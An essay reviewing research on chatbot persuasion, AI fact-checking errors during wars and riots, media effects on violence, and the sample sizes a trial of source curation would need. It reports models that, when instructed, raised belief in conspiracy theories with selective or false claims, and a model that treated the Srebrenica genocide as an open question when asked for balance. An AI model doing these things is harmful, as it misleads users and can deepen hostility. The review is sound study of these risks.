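Giving a chatbot better facts should help people if they respond to facts, but people also respond to claims that merely look like facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They told the AI to argue either for the theory or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it. In the second, the standard GPT-4o had about the same effect, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9.

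The third experiment comes closest of these to testing curation. The researchers told the standard model to use only accurate arguments, and the share of its checkable claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9% when it argued for the theories. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for them, but still lowered belief by 11.0 when it argued against them. Part of the improvement came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed. Making the answers more accurate therefore reduced false beliefs, although the researchers changed the model's instructions, not its sources.

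Accuracy alone didn't prevent the harm, since the standard model still raised belief by 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. It could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context, much as the bushfire posts used a real number to support a false story, and a curator who checks claims one at a time would miss this kind of selection.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points when told to. GPT-5.2 usually argued against it instead, and belief fell by 14 points. All four models now have successors, but the contrast shows how much can depend on a developer's choices after pretraining.

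In the first experiment, people who had heard the case for a theory then had a second conversation in which the AI corrected its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. A user who reads a false answer at home can't count on such an immediate correction.

People's willingness to post about a theory changed differently from their belief in it. After conversations against a theory, the proportion of people who said they would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who said they would post against it rose by 22.2. Conversations in favour of a theory had much smaller effects on willingness to post, even with the models that changed people's beliefs most. People may be more careful about supporting a theory in public than about privately considering it possible.

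### Persuasion and accuracy

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. On average, the conversations moved opinions 9.4 percentage points towards the side the model argued for. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so these changes faded much faster than those in the 2024 conspiracy study.

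Models were most persuasive when their answers contained many checkable claims. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, whereas tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. But the claims also became less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

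The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate and it was no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce many facts apparently runs out of accurate ones. If so, a developer who gave a model better sources but also rewarded it for persuading people could lose much of the benefit of those sources.

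The two research teams' results are compatible, although the teams seem to disagree about whether conversation matters. Hackenburg and colleagues stress that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, which means that the message had 66% to 71% of the conversation's effect. In *Just the Facts*, a single message had an estimated 79% of the effect, with an uncertainty range of 58% to 101%. Both results suggest that a single false answer can have much of the effect of a long exchange.

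### Fact-checks and ordinary research

Most people who ask a chatbot about the news aren't using one instructed to change their minds. In an experiment closer to normal use, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some also saw a fact-check from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), and others saw one written by humans.

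ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines, yet its fact-checks didn't improve discernment. Among people who had to see the fact-checks, discernment fell by 4.5 points, possibly by chance. Human fact-checks raised it by 18.1 points, mainly because people believed more of the true headlines. ChatGPT couldn't help much with the true headlines because it confirmed only three of the 20, wrongly called four false, and said it was unsure about the other 13.

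People were 12.8 percentage points less likely to believe a true headline that ChatGPT had called false, and 9.1 points more likely to believe a false headline when ChatGPT was unsure. The second result weakens the case for having chatbots express doubt when reliable coverage is thin, since some people seem to take "unsure" as a sign that the claim might be true. But that result rests on only two headlines, and a warning that explains why the evidence is missing might work better.

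GPT-3.5 answered without searching the news, so a model with good retrieval should be able to confirm many more true headlines. A later experiment, *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), gives some support for this. Fact-checks by Grok and the AI search engine Perplexity improved the accuracy of beliefs among 1,592 Americans about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew the source. Accurate answers may therefore do less good if part of the public distrusts the company behind them.

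*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared chatbots with the search engines people would otherwise use. 1,147 British participants researched political topics with one or the other. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount. Researching a topic had an effect of 0.26 on the researchers' scale, and the two methods differed by 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.09 to 0.13. In a second trial with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic made no detectable difference.

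This is good evidence that chatbots don't generally misinform people who set out to research established political topics. It is weaker evidence about breaking news, because false answers are more common there and the chatbots in the trials couldn't search the web. Luettgau and colleagues also surveyed 2,499 people after the 2024 British election and estimated that as many as 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information. They note that evidence linking such use to attitudes and behaviour outside experiments is extremely sparse.

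### Chatbots as fact-checkers in wartime

Many people now ask chatbots to check social media posts. Renault and colleagues counted 1,671,841 requests in English for Grok or Perplexity to check a post on X between February and September 2025. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, so part of the disagreement arises because such posts are hard to rate. When both chatbots had rated the same post, one rated it true and the other false 13.6% of the time.

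During the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, people who asked chatbots to verify claims often got more falsehoods, according to The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025). Press reports on that conflict describe individual errors without counting correct answers, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

Better figures exist for the fighting between Israel and Iran a month later. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examines Grok's answers about an AI-generated video, viewed over 6.8 million times, of a destroyed airport. Users asked about it 353 times and Grok replied 312 times. Before X's users added a community note (a correction shown under a post), 31% of Grok's replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% said it showed damage at a different airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite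 answers within the same minute.

Grok started citing the note almost as soon as it appeared. In 67 replies, it cited the note and called the video fake, though in a few others it still treated the video as real. Grok was much more consistent about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, saying in more than 170 replies that it couldn't verify the claim.

Good sources also contributed to errors. Grok relied on coverage by CBS News, Newsweek and CNN when it answered that another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, seemed real. The outlets had accurately reported Iranian strikes, but their reports couldn't show whether this video was genuine, so a list of trusted news sites would not have prevented the error.

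When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Grok could draw on Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service that published 92 articles before the ceasefire on 8 April. Grok mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages, according to *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) by ASL19, the organisation behind Factnameh. ASL19 counted mentions, not correct answers, and Grok still made mistakes. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* describes a video of an earlier Israeli strike in Gaza, which supporters of the Iranian government presented as destruction in Israel and Grok identified as Tehran.

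A chatbot can also discredit something true. In 2025 Grok wrongly identified a photograph of a hungry girl in Gaza as one of a Yazidi girl in Iraq in 2014. DW, the German broadcaster, traced the photograph to an Associated Press photographer who had taken it in Gaza City on 26 July 2025. By the time DW did so, many people on X had repeated Grok's answer and dismissed the picture as a lie.

Similar errors occur during domestic unrest. In Full Fact's tests, two Gemini models wrongly said that a video of people throwing objects at police vehicles was filmed in Belfast after a knife attack there. Grok and one Gemini model said that AI-generated videos of large crowds of Muslims praying in London's streets were real. Google replied that the tests had used outdated models through a developer channel, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims. None of these investigations measured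 whether anyone became more hostile after reading the answers.

### Media and violence

The best-known estimate of how much media content can add to violence comes from the Rwandan genocide of 1994, when the radio station RTLM called for the killing of Tutsi. Rwanda's hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in others nearby. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compares villages that differed mainly in reception. It estimates that the broadcasts led about 51,000 people to take part in the genocide and accounted for roughly 10% of the overall violence. The broadcasts increased militia violence more through spillovers into neighbouring villages than through direct reception.

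Researchers dispute the estimate. A later reanalysis pointed out that people in range of a signal may not have been listening, and found that adding reception to the statistical model didn't improve its predictions for villages not used to fit it. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* discusses the political scientist Scott Straus's objection that the broadcasts mattered only because violence was already under way around the listeners. Straus could be right even if the 10% estimate is correct, because a broadcast might cause extra killings only where other conditions had made them possible.

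Radio can also improve relations. In a field experiment published in 2009, Elizabeth Levy Paluck had some Rwandan communities listen to a soap opera about reconciliation for a year, while others heard one about health. The reconciliation programme changed what listeners thought their neighbours approved of, and some of their behaviour, but did little to change their personal beliefs. Curation, by contrast, is supposed to reduce conflict by correcting beliefs.

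Evidence on social media is more mixed. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021) found that when hostile posts about refugees increased on Facebook in Germany, attacks on refugees rose more in places where more people used the site. This pattern weakened during internet and Facebook outages. But when Nejla Asimovic and colleagues (2021) paid people in Bosnia and Herzegovina to leave Facebook around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, those who left ended up with a lower opinion of other ethnic groups than those who stayed. Facebook may have been one of the few places where some of them met members of those groups.

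These findings show that media can affect violence and attitudes, but they are weak evidence of the size of any effect from chatbots. RTLM broadcast one message to everyone at once, so its listeners knew that others had heard the call to kill. Most chatbot answers are private and differ from user to user. Grok's public replies on X are closer to a broadcast, though many probably reach few readers. The radio study also can't separate the effect of false claims from the effect of threats and direct calls for violence, so removing every false statement from a corpus isn't comparable to removing RTLM.

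### Falsehood, hostility and accurate reports

Hostility can also come before the misinformation. People who already hate a group look for stories that justify the feeling, and others supply them. Social media companies can strengthen this demand by paying for attention. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that X pays users based on the views, likes and shares their posts get, which critics say encouraged fake war footage.

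A study of Russia by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2019) suggests that existing hostility also determines how much harm new media do. Wider use of the social network VK led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalist parties had been popular before VK existed. In those cities, removing false stories might leave most of the hostility intact.

The strongest evidence that falsehood itself contributes to conflict comes from experiments with corrections. *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism* (Badrinathan, Chauchard and Siddiqui, 2024) reports in-person experiments in Punjab, Pakistan, and Uttar Pradesh, India, where rumours about religious minorities have preceded mob attacks. Correcting the rumours reduced support for vigilante violence. Since the researchers controlled who received a correction, existing hostility can't explain the difference. The experiments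 measured stated support, and whether that support leads people to take part in attacks remains untested.

The riots in England in the summer of 2024 show why that step matters. After a 17-year-old killed three girls in Southport on 29 July, a false story spread that he was a Muslim asylum seeker, and a crowd attacked the town's mosque the next day. On 1 August a judge allowed the press to name the attacker, who was born in Cardiff, but the worst rioting came that weekend. The false story probably helped to start the riots, but correcting it didn't stop them. By then many rioters had other grievances and were following each other's example.

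Accurate information can also inflame people, so the goals of making a chatbot truthful and keeping its readers calm will sometimes conflict. On the first day of the 2026 war, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed 160 children and five staff members. Some posts claimed that the footage came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings. These correct answers may well have made some readers angrier than the false claims would have.

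*Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) counts neutral answers about atrocities as failures when courts or strong evidence have already established responsibility, even though a developer might prefer such answers as a way to keep people calm. The study tested nine model configurations in 90 conversations each, set in conflicts such as those in Myanmar and the Balkans. Another AI model scored each conversation, and two peacebuilding practitioners rated a sample to help set the scoring rules. Failure rates ranged from 6% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for Grok 4.

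Asking for balance was the most effective way to make models fail. In the 15 conversations per model where the user did this, five of the nine configurations failed at least 80% of the time. One user asked Grok 4 to present the Srebrenica genocide as an open question. The model removed the word "genocide" from the title and presented the legal finding as one view among several, even though two international courts have ruled that it was genocide. The failures were worst on average for the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, which have been written about extensively, so a shortage of text doesn't explain the failures.

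These results have two weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the answers and was also one of the models tested, and models may favour their own style of answer. Kryshtal also judged the answers by principles from peacebuilding and didn't test how people react to them, so we don't know from these results whether false balance angers victims, reassures deniers, or has little effect on either.

Chatbots may also be able to reduce hostility without correcting facts. *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023) tested an AI that suggested rewordings to people about to send messages in a political argument. They could accept, edit or ignore the suggestions. The assistant improved the quality of the conversations and strengthened people's commitment to treating opponents as legitimate participants in democracy. Cleaning a training corpus would not obviously have that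 effect.

### A trial of curation

None of the experiments described here made a model's training text or search results more reliable and then measured people's beliefs or hostility. Some researchers trained models further, but only to make them more persuasive or to remove their safeguards. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) compared a control group, a set of links, static material and a fact-checking chatbot in three countries, with about 1,560 participants in India alone. That design varies the kind of help people get, whereas a trial of curation would give everyone the same chatbot and vary only its sources.

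Researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot with ordinary web search or to the same model with curated search, without telling them which they had. Everyone would ask about the same recent claims, some false and some surprising but true. Before the session, straight after it and a month later, participants would rate each claim and say whether they would share it. They would also rate their feelings towards the groups the claims concerned, and split a small sum of real money between charities that help different groups. The split is harder to fake than a survey answer. At the end, the researchers would correct any false answers people had seen.

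The expected effect is small, because the two versions would often give the same answer. Suppose curation cuts false answers from 30% to 12%, as in the invented example of curated search, so that 18 people in 100 see a true answer instead of a false one. Suppose also that seeing the false answer leaves a person 10 points more confident in a false claim than the true answer would. The groups would then differ by an average of 0.18 × 10 = 1.8 points.

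The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² × (1 − r²) / d²

where d is the difference to detect and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The correlation r between a person's ratings before and after reduces the sample, because the first rating helps predict the second. Ratings in *Just the Facts* had a standard deviation of about 25 after the conversation. With r = 0.6, which is a guess:

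n = 2 × 7.84 × 625 × 0.64 / 3.24 ≈ 1,940

The table shows the results of the same formula for two smaller effects. The calculation assumes that 40% of the change in belief remains after a month, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. It also assumes that hostility changes by a fifth as much as belief, which is another guess.

| Outcome | Expected difference | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief straight afterwards | 1.8 points | 1,940 |
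| Belief a month later | 0.72 points | 12,100 |
| Hostility straight afterwards | 0.36 points | 48,400 |

About 78% of participants in one of the 2024 conspiracy experiments completed a follow-up after 12 days. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 15,500 people per group to still have 12,100 after a month. The trial of hostility would need more people in total than all of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments combined. Asking each person about several claims would somewhat reduce the number of people needed.

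Violence is much harder to study. People talk to their neighbours, so researchers would have to assign whole towns to one version of a chatbot, which only a company could do. Even if incidents were independent, detecting a 10% reduction would take about 1,490 incidents in the towns with the ordinary version. Yanagizawa-Drott attributed 10% of the violence to a radio station that openly called for killing, and better search results would surely have a smaller effect. Detecting a 1% reduction would take about 156,000 incidents.

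A sensible first trial would therefore have belief as its primary outcome and hostility as a secondary one, with about 2,000 people per group. Finding no change in hostility would rule out a large effect, but not the smaller effect that curation might plausibly have.
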